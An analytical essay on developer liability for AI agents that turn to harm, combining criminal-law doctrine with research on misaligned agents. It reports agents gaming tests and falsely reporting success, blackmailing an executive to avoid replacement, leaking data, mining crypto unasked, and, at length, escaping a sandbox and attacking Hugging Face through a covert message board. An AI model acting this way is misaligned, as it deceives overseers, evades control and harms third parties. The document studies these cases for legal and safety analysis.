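# Are developers innocent when an AI trained for good purposes turns to harm on its own?

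## What would it mean for the developers to be the innocent agents?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal with little human supervision. It plans, operates other software, sends messages and sometimes spends money. Companies train agents for lawful and useful work, but some of these agents have done harm that nobody asked for. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and lawsuits followed. Criminal courts, civil courts and moral philosophers have different ways of deciding who is responsible for such harm. Some people argue that the machine is the wrongdoer and its developers are innocent. They usually add that liability would discourage the building of advanced AI.

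In a hypothetical case, a company trains an assistant to raise money for hospitals. The assistant writes to donors, reminds them of their pledges and sends them payment links. The company is both the developer, because it trained the assistant, and the deployer, because it put the assistant to work. A hospital's fundraising office, which gives the assistant its tasks, is the user. Months after release, while searching the web for ways to improve its letters, the assistant reads an article about invoice fraud, in which a criminal sends out convincing bills for things nobody ordered. Although nobody at the company or the hospital asked it to, the assistant begins sending donors invoices for pledges they never made, and some donors pay.

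Researchers call such behaviour misalignment: a system's pursuit of ends, or use of means, that its developers and users did not want. The training was legitimate, in the sense that it had a lawful purpose and nobody intended harm. Legitimate training can still be careless training, however, and the case comes in four versions that differ in what the company knew and did:

- In version A, nobody had ever seen an AI system do anything of the kind.
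- In version B, developers knew in general that such systems sometimes turn to dishonest means, and this company took all reasonable care against it.
- In version C, the company's own tests had shown the assistant inventing invoices, and the company released it unfixed.
- In version D, alarms went off while the assistant was sending the invoices, and the company's staff ignored them.

### Guilty act and guilty mind

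Most crimes have two parts, a guilty act and a guilty mind. The guilty act (*actus reus*) is the forbidden conduct, together with any circumstances and consequences in the definition of the offence. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of criminal damage in its 2007 report *Participating in Crime*. Someone must do something (conduct) that damages or destroys property (consequence) belonging to another person (circumstance). The guilty mind (*mens rea*) is the accompanying blameworthy mental state, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. Recklessness roughly means knowingly taking a risk without good reason.

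Negligence fits this scheme poorly, because the Commission counts it as a kind of fault even though it may not depend on a person's actual state of mind. Someone who honestly believes something can still be negligent if no reasonable person would have believed it. There are also no-fault offences, such as driving with too much alcohol in the blood, where the driver's ignorance is no defence. English courts presume that Parliament did not mean to create a no-fault offence unless the statute makes that clear.

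Fraud requires dishonesty. In the fundraising case, the false invoices in the donors' inboxes show the guilty act, but the guilty mind is harder to find.

### Innocent agency

An innocent agent is someone who performs the act of a crime without a guilty mind, while the real offender uses them to commit it. In the Law Commission's example, one person asks another to deliver a parcel bomb, the messenger has no idea what is in the parcel, and the recipient dies. A person who helps with a crime is normally guilty only if somebody else has committed it, and the messenger has not committed murder, so the sender would not normally be guilty as a helper. Courts instead treat the sender as the killer.

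The classic case is *Saunders and Archer*, from the 1570s. *The Poisoned Apple of Malice* (Crofts 2013) reprints the account by the law reporter Edmund Plowden. John Saunders wanted to kill his wife to marry another woman. Alexander Archer advised him to use poison and bought it. Saunders gave it to his wife, who was ill, in a roasted apple. She ate a little and gave the rest to their three-year-old daughter. Saunders told his wife that apples were not good for such small children, but he watched the girl eat and did not take the apple away, for fear of suspicion. The wife recovered and the daughter died. Saunders was guilty of murder, but his wife was not, "because ignorant" of the poison.

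The case is a slightly odd example because Saunders did not choose his wife as the means of killing the child. He meant to kill her. Crofts notes that modern lawyers cite the case for transferred malice, the rule that someone who sets out to kill one person and accidentally kills another is still a murderer. Saunders was guilty even though he had not planned the child's death, because he had set out to kill. His intent matters when using the apple as a model for AI, since the developers in the fundraising case set out to help hospitals.

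*Cogan and Leak*, an English appeal of 1975, is a purer example. Leak persuaded his friend Cogan to have sex with Leak's wife, who did not consent. Cogan's defence was that he believed she did. Krook (2026) writes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a paper on AI agents that recruit people into crimes, that the friend was not charged. But according to Quimbee's case brief, *Regina v. Cogan and Leak*, Cogan was convicted of rape at trial because his belief was unreasonable. The Court of Appeal overturned that verdict because, according to the summary of the judgment in *Regina v Cogan and Another*, the House of Lords had just decided in *Morgan* that a real belief in consent was an answer to the charge even if it was unreasonable. Leak's conviction stood. The judges wrote that he had used Cogan "as a means to procure a criminal purpose".

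Whether an agent is innocent depends on the standard of fault in the offence. Cogan went free because a court found nothing in his own state of mind that the law at the time counted as fault, not because somebody had used him. Under the Sexual Offences Act 2003, a belief in consent must be reasonable, so on the same facts Cogan would be guilty now, and nobody could call him an innocent agent.

Lawyers have disagreed about how far the doctrine extends. The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams thought it a "violent wrench of the English language" to say that Leak had himself committed the rape. Older cases also left it unclear whether the offender must intend to act through the agent. The Law Commission thought this intention was necessary, and proposed a statute under which the offender must intend to cause someone to do the forbidden act, must actually cause them to do it, and must have the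 fault that the offence requires. These were proposals for reform, but the examples given with them are the closest the English material comes to the problem of an AI that turns to harm on its own.

In one example, an adult promises a nine-year-old boy a present for stealing his grandmother's video recorder. The boy cannot find it and takes a radio instead. The adult is still guilty of theft, because a change in the details makes no difference. If the boy had lost his temper and set fire to the house, the adult would not be guilty of arson.

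In another, a father gives his six-year-old son money and sends him to buy milk. The boy takes the milk without paying. The father is not guilty of theft, because he was not dishonest. This is almost the same as the fundraising case, since in both the errand is lawful but is carried out by unlawful means that the person who gave it never had in mind.

In the third example, a man forgets that he has left a loaded shotgun on the kitchen table, and his seven-year-old son picks it up and accidentally kills the postman. The Commission would not treat the son as the father's innocent agent, since the father never meant to act through him. The father could still be guilty of manslaughter in his own right if a court found that he was grossly negligent and that leaving the gun there was a sufficiently direct cause of the death. I think version C of the fundraising case is much closer to the shotgun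 example than to the milk example, and version D is closer still.

### The machine as the innocent agent

When legal writers bring this doctrine to AI, they normally put the machine in the child's place. Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, proposed three models of liability and called the first "perpetration-via-another". Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, summarises it with a comparison to a dog: if an owner orders a dog to attack somebody, the dog cannot form a guilty mind and the owner is the offender. On this model an AI program is the innocent agent, and the programmer or the user who directs it is the perpetrator. (Hallevy's other two models concern harms that are the natural and probable consequence of someone's conduct, and direct liability for the AI itself.)

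Writers in neighbouring fields start with the same assumption. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes* (2026) lists perpetration through another person as an established way of being responsible for an international crime. *The Phantom Agent* (2026) treats AI systems as agents without legal personality whose conduct is attributable to identifiable human principals.

Hallevy's first model works well for a person who builds or instructs a machine to do harm, but badly for the fundraising case. *Machina Sapiens Criminalis* (Bar News, 2021), an article for Australian barristers, says the model is probably unsuitable when an AI system offends based on its own accumulated experience, or commits an offence that its software was not designed to commit. The fundraising assistant does both, and no one directed the harm, as Leak did or as an owner does by setting a dog on someone.

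### The argument turned round

Swap the roles in Hallevy's first model, so that the machine is the offender and the humans are the innocent ones, and the result is an argument for the developers:

1. The developers trained the system lawfully and for a good purpose.
2. The system itself chose the harm, using information that it picked up after release.
3. The developers neither intended the harm nor foresaw it.
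4. Therefore the system is the offender, and the developers are innocent.

This argument has some merit. Nobody prosecutes a chemistry teacher when a former pupil poisons someone, roughly for the reasons given in premises 1 to 3. English law has a more exact version of this idea, in which one person's free and informed choice can break the causal link between another person's conduct and an offence. The Law Commission imagines a host who keeps refilling a guest's wine glass, hoping that the guest will drive home, fail a breath test and lose a driving licence that they both need for the same job. Even if all of this happens, in the Commission's view the host has not caused the offence, because the guest knew what was in the glass and acted as an "autonomous and fully informed individual".

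Two things weaken the comparison. First, the assistant would have to resemble the dinner guest, but most lawyers would sooner compare it to the six-year-old in the grocer's shop. Krook, for one, holds that under present law an AI system has neither legal personality nor a mind that could be guilty. Second, the Commission would still convict the host of the guest's offence, for having assisted and encouraged it. The host wanted the offence to happen, which the developers did not, but the example shows that one party's free choice does not by itself clear everybody else.

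Krook discusses a similar case, in which a user tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money" and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. Krook concludes that the user and the developer escape criminal liability because they intended no crime, and that the system escapes it because it cannot have intent in law. So Krook accepts something like premise 3 but rejects the conclusion that the system is the offender. The result is a responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for cases where harm is done and no one can fairly be held responsible for it. Krook regards this as unjust to the victim and wants new offences that would reach developers, some of them without any requirement of fault. The numbered argument uses the developers' lack of intent as a defence, while Krook treats it as a reason to change the law.

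### Who fits the label

An innocent agent performs the guilty act, and does so because a guilty person has arranged it. The developers of the fundraising assistant meet neither condition. They sent no invoices, and the assistant did not use them to send any, since they had finished training it months before it read the article about fraud.

Developers could be innocent agents in some cases. Suppose a saboteur slips corrupted text into the training data, and the company unknowingly releases a system that robs donors on the saboteur's behalf. The company could then be an innocent agent in the ordinary sense, with a human offender behind it. Similarly, if the assistant tricks an engineer into handing over the donors' bank details, the engineer could be the assistant's innocent agent. But the numbered argument is supposed to cover the simpler case, which involves neither sabotage nor trickery.

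The people Krook calls taskers best fit the description of innocent agents. An AI agent with a payment card can hire humans through online labour platforms, and one platform, RentAHuman, exists for that purpose. Krook imagines a user who gets round an agent's safeguards to plan a terrorist attack. The agent divides the work into errands: one person buys fertiliser, another buys a backpack, another rents storage space, another finds the location of a big sporting event, and another buys tickets. Each errand is legal, and someone who knows about only one of them has no guilty mind. In the fundraising case, someone the assistant pays to print and post the false invoices would be in the same position if they suspected nothing. Krook thinks a tasker who suspects something but prefers not to ask may well be guilty.

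Even the tasker does not fit the doctrine perfectly when the AI has acted on its own. In Krook's terrorism example, the user is the guilty principal. But only the assistant is directing the person who posts the fundraising assistant's invoices, and the doctrine requires an offender. So although the tasker is innocent, it is unclear whose agent they are.

For the developers, then, "innocent" has to mean "without fault" rather than have its technical meaning, and the doctrine of innocent agency is no help in proving that they are without fault. As Cogan's case shows, a court first decides that the person who did the act lacked the required fault, and only then looks for someone who used them. Calling the developers innocent agents and inferring that they are blameless therefore assumes what is in dispute.

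Even if the machine could be guilty, its guilt would not make the developers innocent, because more than one party can be guilty of an offence for the same harm. In another of the Law Commission's examples, a man who wants someone dead gives a second man a gun and says it is loaded with blanks. The second man knows the victim has a serious heart condition but means only to frighten him. He fires, and a live round kills the victim. The first man is guilty of murder, while the second is innocent of murder but guilty of manslaughter. A company could likewise be innocent of fraud and still have committed some offence of carelessness.

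The argument therefore depends on its premises, and how well they hold varies across the four versions of the case. Premise 1 is true in all four. But the company surely looks worse in version D than in version A, so the lawful purpose of the training cannot settle whether it is innocent. Premise 3 is true in version A. In version B it is true of this particular fraud but not of the general risk. In version C it is hard to defend at all, and in version D it is false once anyone has read an alarm.

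Premise 3 also has a gap, because it concerns what the developers actually foresaw, and a company that runs no tests will foresee very little. The usual legal test for carelessness is foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the developer's position would have expected harm of this kind. A developer that doesn't look for harm can therefore meet the standard in Premise 3 and, for the same reason, be careless under the legal test.

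### Blame, guilt and compensation

"Without fault" still covers three separate questions, and the numbered argument runs them together.

Moral blame depends on whether the developers acted badly, given what they knew and what they should have found out. A company can deserve it without breaking any law. Criminal guilt is narrower, because a prosecutor must name an offence and prove every part of it, including the required state of mind. A court can therefore acquit people who behaved quite badly.

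The duty to pay compensation belongs to civil law, where the developers' good intentions count for much less. The ordinary claim is negligence, a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. According to Kingston, the injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and injured them as a result. Kingston's list of possible breaches for an AI system includes errors that the developer could have detected and inadequate warnings. A negligence claim does not require a guilty mind. Under strict liability, which in many countries covers certain defective products, a defendant may have to pay without even having been careless.

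Version B shows how much moral blame, criminal guilt and the duty to repay can differ. The company knew of the general risk and did everything it reasonably could, so it is hard to blame morally and harder to convict. But the donors have lost their money, and the company's good character does not settle whether it should repay them. The company looks safer on every count in Version A, but only if a fraud that nobody in the field had any warning of could really happen. That depends on how a system trained for good purposes comes to do harm, and on what its developers can see beforehand.

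## How does a system trained for good purposes come to do harm on its own?

Most AI agents run on a large language model, a program that generates text using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to continue text from a vast collection of documents. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on chosen examples. Training usually also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make whatever scored well more likely. After release, the weights normally stay fixed. What the agent reads on the web or in its files becomes part of the text it is working from, so it affects what the agent does next without changing the weights.

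The fundraising assistant's readiness to use a dishonest method came from training, and the developer could have looked for it during training. Defenders of the developers stress that the assistant learned the method after release, from an article about invoice fraud. But the article did not change the assistant's weights, and the assistant would probably have reacted to it the same way on the day of release.

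The assistant's goal also matters. An agent may pursue a goal that nobody gave it, such as collecting donations for itself, or pursue its assigned goal by harmful means. The fundraising assistant does the second if the money from the false invoices still goes to the hospital. The agents in most of the documented cases also do the second.

### A reward that pays for the wrong thing

Developers can rarely score exactly what they want, so they score something that usually goes with it, such as passed tests in place of working software. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns the score without doing the job. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes some early examples that DeepMind researchers collected in 2020. A simulated boat circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing its race. A simulated claw hovered in front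 of a ball, and the human judge thought the claw had grabbed it.

A company training the fundraising assistant would be tempted to score it by money received. That score would count payment of a false invoice the same as payment of a pledge. If the assistant bills the wrong simulated donor and the donor pays, training makes such bills more likely, although nobody at the company wants them.

A habit of this kind can also pass from one model to the next. OpenAI says it trained a model to have a "Nerdy" personality, and outputs that mentioned goblins happened to score higher. OpenAI used some of those outputs to fine-tune new models, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins.

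Telling a model not to cheat does not reliably stop it. In a 2025 test, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, recorded reward hacking in 80% of attempts with the original prompt. The rate was still 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat", and it was 95% when METR asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended.

The 2026 figures that Rogero collects are no better. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one programming test. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another test. The reviewing model judged that Opus 4.8 had looked up a known answer in 63% of the successful attempts. Transluce, a research group, studied real coding sessions rather than scored tests and found flagrant or highly consequential cheating, such as false reports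 of success, in nearly 2% of them. Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often.

Cheating on a programming test is very different from defrauding donors, but a study Anthropic published in November 2025 links the two. Anthropic trained a model on real coding tasks like those it uses to build its products, and the model learned to cheat at them. According to Rogero, rates of other bad behaviour then rose drastically, including deception and sabotage of safety research. Further training with human feedback removed this behaviour in casual chats but not in more complex tasks.

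When the researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, the wider misbehaviour almost disappeared, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. One explanation is that a model allowed to cheat is still learning to follow instructions. Rogero notes that this method has gaps and that nobody understands well why it works. The study does not show that a released product behaved this way, and Anthropic said that standard safety tests could still detect the misaligned models.

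Developers choose the score and decide to train on tasks where cheating raises it. Anyone who trains an agent this way should expect some reward hacking, though not necessarily the particular trick. Since November 2025, they should also expect that it may spread to other behavior.

### A goal that fits the training and fails outside it

A model can learn the wrong goal even if every training example is scored correctly, because several goals would have earned the same scores. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the fundraising assistant trains only on donors who pledged money. The goals "collect what donors owe" and "get donors to pay" then produce the same letters and the same scores. The difference appears only after release, when the assistant learns of a way to get money from people who owe nothing.

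The standard example is a model that was supposed to detect pneumonia in X-rays. It learned to recognise which hospital took the picture, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, and it did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals. Rogero counts this as reward hacking, and the two categories overlap.

In what OpenAI calls reward-seeking, a model learns to pursue whatever its grader rewards instead of what its designers intended. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, fine-tuned OpenAI's o3 model on made-up facts about what users, developers and the grader wanted. When human instructions conflicted with the grader's preferences, the model strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training went on. The researchers created these conflicts, so the experiment does not measure how often they arise in ordinary work.

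Here the developer chooses the training examples and the conditions for testing the result. The general risk is well known, but a particular case is harder to spot than reward hacking because the behaviour looks correct throughout training. A developer has to test the system in unfamiliar conditions to find it, which for an assistant with web access would include showing it some articles about fraud.

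### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is stranger than ordinary goal misgeneralisation, in which the unwanted behaviour at least resembles the task. Training on one narrow task changes how the model behaves on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming. In one, it suggested hiring a hitman to deal with a husband, and in another it said that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate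 was about 50%.

In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent implied by the flaws matters more than the flaws themselves. An assistant that secretly adds security holes to a trusting user's work is behaving maliciously, and the model seems to learn to be malicious as well as to write insecure code.

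Other researchers got similar results from different kinds of bad data, including poor medical advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varies a good deal from question to question.

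These experiments differ somewhat from the fundraising case. The experimenters made the training data bad on purpose, mostly by having AI models write it, and in one follow-up study at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared. The main results are also answers to questions, which another model graded. Betley and colleagues accept that such tests may not predict practical harm. They describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, so the answers are not evidence of a plan.

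A legitimate company could cause something similar by accident if it fine-tuned its assistant on the most profitable letters from real charities without noticing that many of them mislead their readers. The company chooses the training data and how carefully to check it. Before the first version of the insecure-code study came out in February 2025, a developer could hardly have expected the result, which surprised even researchers in the field. That is about the closest published case to a real version A. A developer who fine-tuned on misleading letters a year later would have had much less excuse.

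### Harmful means to an assigned end

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 leading models under the name "Agentic Misalignment". Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, describes the set-up. Each model managed the email of a fictional company, usually with a benign goal such as promoting American industry. The emails showed that an executive called Kyle was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and the lowest rate among five leading models from different companies was 79%.

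In a second scenario, the company's new direction conflicted with the model's assigned goal, and an apparent competitor asked for confidential plans. Although nobody threatened to replace them, all 16 models leaked the plans at least some of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in 4% of runs, and several others in 99% or 100%.

These numbers don't measure how often models cause harm in ordinary use. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic deliberately forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and noted that real deployments usually offer other options. Anthropic called a further scenario, in which the model could let the executive die, "extremely contrived". The tests do show that the conflict caused the harmful behavior. In control runs without it, the models neither blackmailed nor leaked, except that one model leaked once in a hundred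 samples.

Anthropic later attributed Claude's behaviour to a gap in its safety training (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). Almost all of that training consisted of chat conversations, whereas the tests had the model use tools. The researchers think Claude therefore fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AIs that misbehave.

Showing the model about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations only reduced misalignment from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. Better training was therefore possible, but developers chose to give agents safety training designed for chatbots. They could have expected this mismatch to cause trouble, though probably not blackmail in particular.

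In one real case, a volunteer who maintains a piece of free software rejected a contribution from an AI agent, and the agent published an attack on him to make him change his mind. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) calls it a real-world warning sign.

In 2026 Anthropic also assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

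Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a fuller analysis, it also blamed the models for recklessness and for a biased reading of the evidence that the internet was real. It found no evidence that the models had any goal beyond their assigned exercises, which makes this a clear case of using harmful means to reach an assigned goal. One model broke off its attack when it realised that its target was real, and another tried several times to abort the task. The humans had asked the models to hack, run them without the usual safeguards, and failed to cut their internet connection.

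Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation to see how common the behaviour was. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. These rates are probably too high, because the program running the simulation pushed the models to behave badly.

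It is also unclear whether simulations overstate or understate what agents do when they believe a situation is real. In every harmful run, the model had correctly stated that at least part of the situation was fake. In the 2025 tests, however, models that suspected they were being tested behaved better, according to Salib.

All of these agents were working on computer systems or in offices, and none was raising money. The closest match to the fundraising case is a business simulation that Anthropic mentions briefly, in which Claude Fable 5 reasoned its way into price-fixing even though it had earlier described the practice as unethical.

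### Information met after release

The blackmail tests also show that an agent's behavior can depend heavily on what it reads. The models learned of Kyle's affair from an inbox, not from their training data. In control runs where the emails contained no threat, the same models did almost no harm. In one of the hacking incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company partly because the company happened to have the same name as the fictional target.

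Stored records can carry an attitude from one session to the next. Lynch and colleagues built a simulation in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro began with very little information about earlier events. It learned from old messages that its managers had overruled its objection to an experiment, and it then took up the objection again.

Information can also come from other agents, or from people who plant it. Krook's list of the causes of AI crime includes prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in text that the agent will read. The article about invoice fraud only described how the fraud works. If it had contained hidden instructions, the case would have a human wrongdoer.

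The best evidence on how training and information combine comes from another of Anthropic's simulations, a simplified version of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The models could find a message board where other agents had left notes on how to carry out the attack. None of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack attacked in 38% of runs. All the models had access to the notes, so the difference came from training.

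That counts against premise 2 of the argument for the developers. Information that an agent acquires in use can lead to harm, but what the agent does with it depends largely on weights that the developer set. The simulation was simple and the variant was extreme, so they don't show that information never matters by itself.

The deployer also chooses what the agent may read and what it may do without a human's approval. Anyone who gives an agent access to the web can predict that it will read about crime sooner or later, even though no one could have predicted that the assistant would find that particular article.

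### Ends that nobody assigned

There is less evidence that agents adopt harmful ends of their own. The most famous possible example is ROME, an agent that an Alibaba-affiliated team was training to write software. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker until it found that the violations kept recurring at times when the agent was running code. The team then found in the logs that the agent had started these actions itself and had diverted computing power to mining.

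Nobody had asked the agent to mine, and its tasks did not require mining, so it does not seem to have mined in order to complete them. This does not show that it wanted money. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of using tools under reinforcement learning, but the term does little to explain it. The team does not report how often the mining happened or any experiment that isolates the cause.

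The team chose to let an agent in training run code on servers from which it could reach other systems, and did not anticipate the result. But the team responded to the alarms and then built new safety data for training, which is the opposite of what the staff do in version D.

Some of the blackmail tests also suggest that models can pursue goals nobody gave them. According to Salib, models blackmailed at high rates even when they had no explicit goal and their replacement would have shared their goals. The obvious explanation is that they were trying to preserve themselves, but Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model may instead have been continuing a familiar kind of story.

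In the simulation with the disputed experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those. Among the 11 other models, only one interfered covertly, and only once. Here the end Gemini pursued did conflict with the users' instructions. But the researchers had written the earlier objections into the files and had searched for scenarios that would produce failures. Gemini also remarked in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test.

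METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could make these deployments very hard to shut down. The conclusion concerns what the agents could do, not what they had done. The companies could remove non-public information and could have left the exercise without anyone being told.

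Wiblin, discussing the report, traces the motive for such harm to training that rewards agents for appearing to solve a problem by whatever means they can find. If that is right, even a rogue deployment might begin as a harmful way to pursue an assigned goal.

### What developers could have read by mid-2026

Most of these risks were public well before the attack on Hugging Face:

- Betley and colleagues cite Amodei and others (2016) on reward hacking and Langosco and others (2022) on goal misgeneralisation.
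- In 2024 Anthropic published experiments on how gaming a reward could develop into more serious misbehaviour.
- In February 2025 the first version of the insecure-code study described emergent misalignment.
- In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a safety report that described deception and blackmail in tests. As Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) records, executives acknowledged the behaviour but insisted that the model was safe after fixes.
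- In June 2025 Anthropic extended the blackmail tests to models from other companies, and METR published its findings on reward hacking.
- In November 2025 Anthropic showed that reward hacking could spread into sabotage.
- In December 2025 the ROME team described the unauthorised mining, which reached a wider public in March 2026 through Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).
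- In May 2026 METR published its assessment of agents inside four leading companies.

Version A of the fundraising case requires that nobody had ever seen an AI system do anything similar. Whether that was still possible by mid-2026 depends on what counts as similar. These publications do not describe an assistant that sends false invoices to hospital donors, so if only that behavior counts, a company could still have been in version A. If using any dishonest means to reach an assigned goal counts, version A was no longer possible by June 2025 at the latest, at least for anyone who followed the field.

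The broader description seems fairer, because a company can test whether its assistant will deceive people for money without thinking of invoices. Courts face a similar question when they decide whether a harm was foreseeable.

Version A can still occur when the route to harm is new, as emergent misalignment was at the start of 2025, and there will probably be more such surprises. But the situation Anthropic described after its four incidents is more common. Anthropic did not consider the misalignment to be of a new kind, yet its audits before release had not revealed how severe it was. A developer in that position knows about the danger in general but has failed to find it in its own model. It is in version B if its tests were reasonable. Otherwise, it cannot claim to have taken all reasonable care, even though it never saw the warning that the company in version C ignored.

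## What happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face?

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Before it releases a model, the company measures what malicious users could do with it and decides which safeguards to add. One of the tests, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag.

OpenAI wanted to see the models' full ability, so it ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In its first public statement on the attack, OpenAI (2026) said the models were also less inclined than usual to refuse such work. Safety therefore depended on isolating the agents. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer with no direct access to the internet. It could install software only through Artifactory, a package store with internet access that OpenAI ran on its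 own servers.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the research group Redwood Research. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had trained the research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents.

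That persistence mattered because many tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken through the intended flaw. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack were among those 198.

OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so there is no customer to share the blame. It had told the models to hack but, as KQED points out, not to leave the test or break into another company.

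### The signs before July

The trouble started during training on 8 May 2026, when OpenAI gave an agent without internet access a spreadsheet task that required files from the web. The agent tried to reach them by breaking through Artifactory, but failed. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found the note and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board even though OpenAI meant to keep them apart.

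By 26 May agents had found a flaw in Artifactory that let them reach the internet. Around the same time a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board, and also noticed some forbidden internet access. Also on 26 May, more than six weeks before the July attack, agents on an unrelated task found six Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed on the web and used them to create files on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the attack, and does not say whether anyone there noticed the use of the tokens at the time.

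On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the alert to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run, and the agents kept using their administrator access for another week.

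Late on 4 July the agents' activity brought Artifactory down. While restoring it on 5 July, staff found an unauthorised administrator account and took the service offline. They blocked the route the agents had used, withdrew a shared password and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. OpenAI says the leaders handling the incident did not know about the board or what the messages meant, although other staff had seen it in late May and again on 27 June. The tests resumed on 7 July.

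### The attack

By 8 July agents were back on the internet, and that evening one of them started a new message board by writing messages into folder names. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. It also found that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which describes the intrusion as an attempt to steal the solutions. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was graded. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flags, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also check how they had obtained the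 flags. They hoped that records on Hugging Face would help them fool the grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved an agent's score, since it could have passed by handing in the calculated flag.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the web and posted them to the board. Early the next day, a Saturday, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers expose secrets stored on them, and by the afternoon agents were running commands on the servers. They eventually ran code on 41 servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems, and downloaded four private code repositories.

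Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. Most of them failed, according to Fortune (2026). The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed related to the tests. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that the agents ran every destructive command they issued to the company's cloud systems as a simulation. The damage was small compared with what the agents' access would have allowed.

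Many agents recognised that they were doing something they should not. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's August review of the case, quotes from their chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. One agent wrote that the user had asked it to attack the test target, not Hugging Face, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Others refused. One wrote "clearly unethical. We won't" after noting that agents on the board were breaking into Hugging Face.

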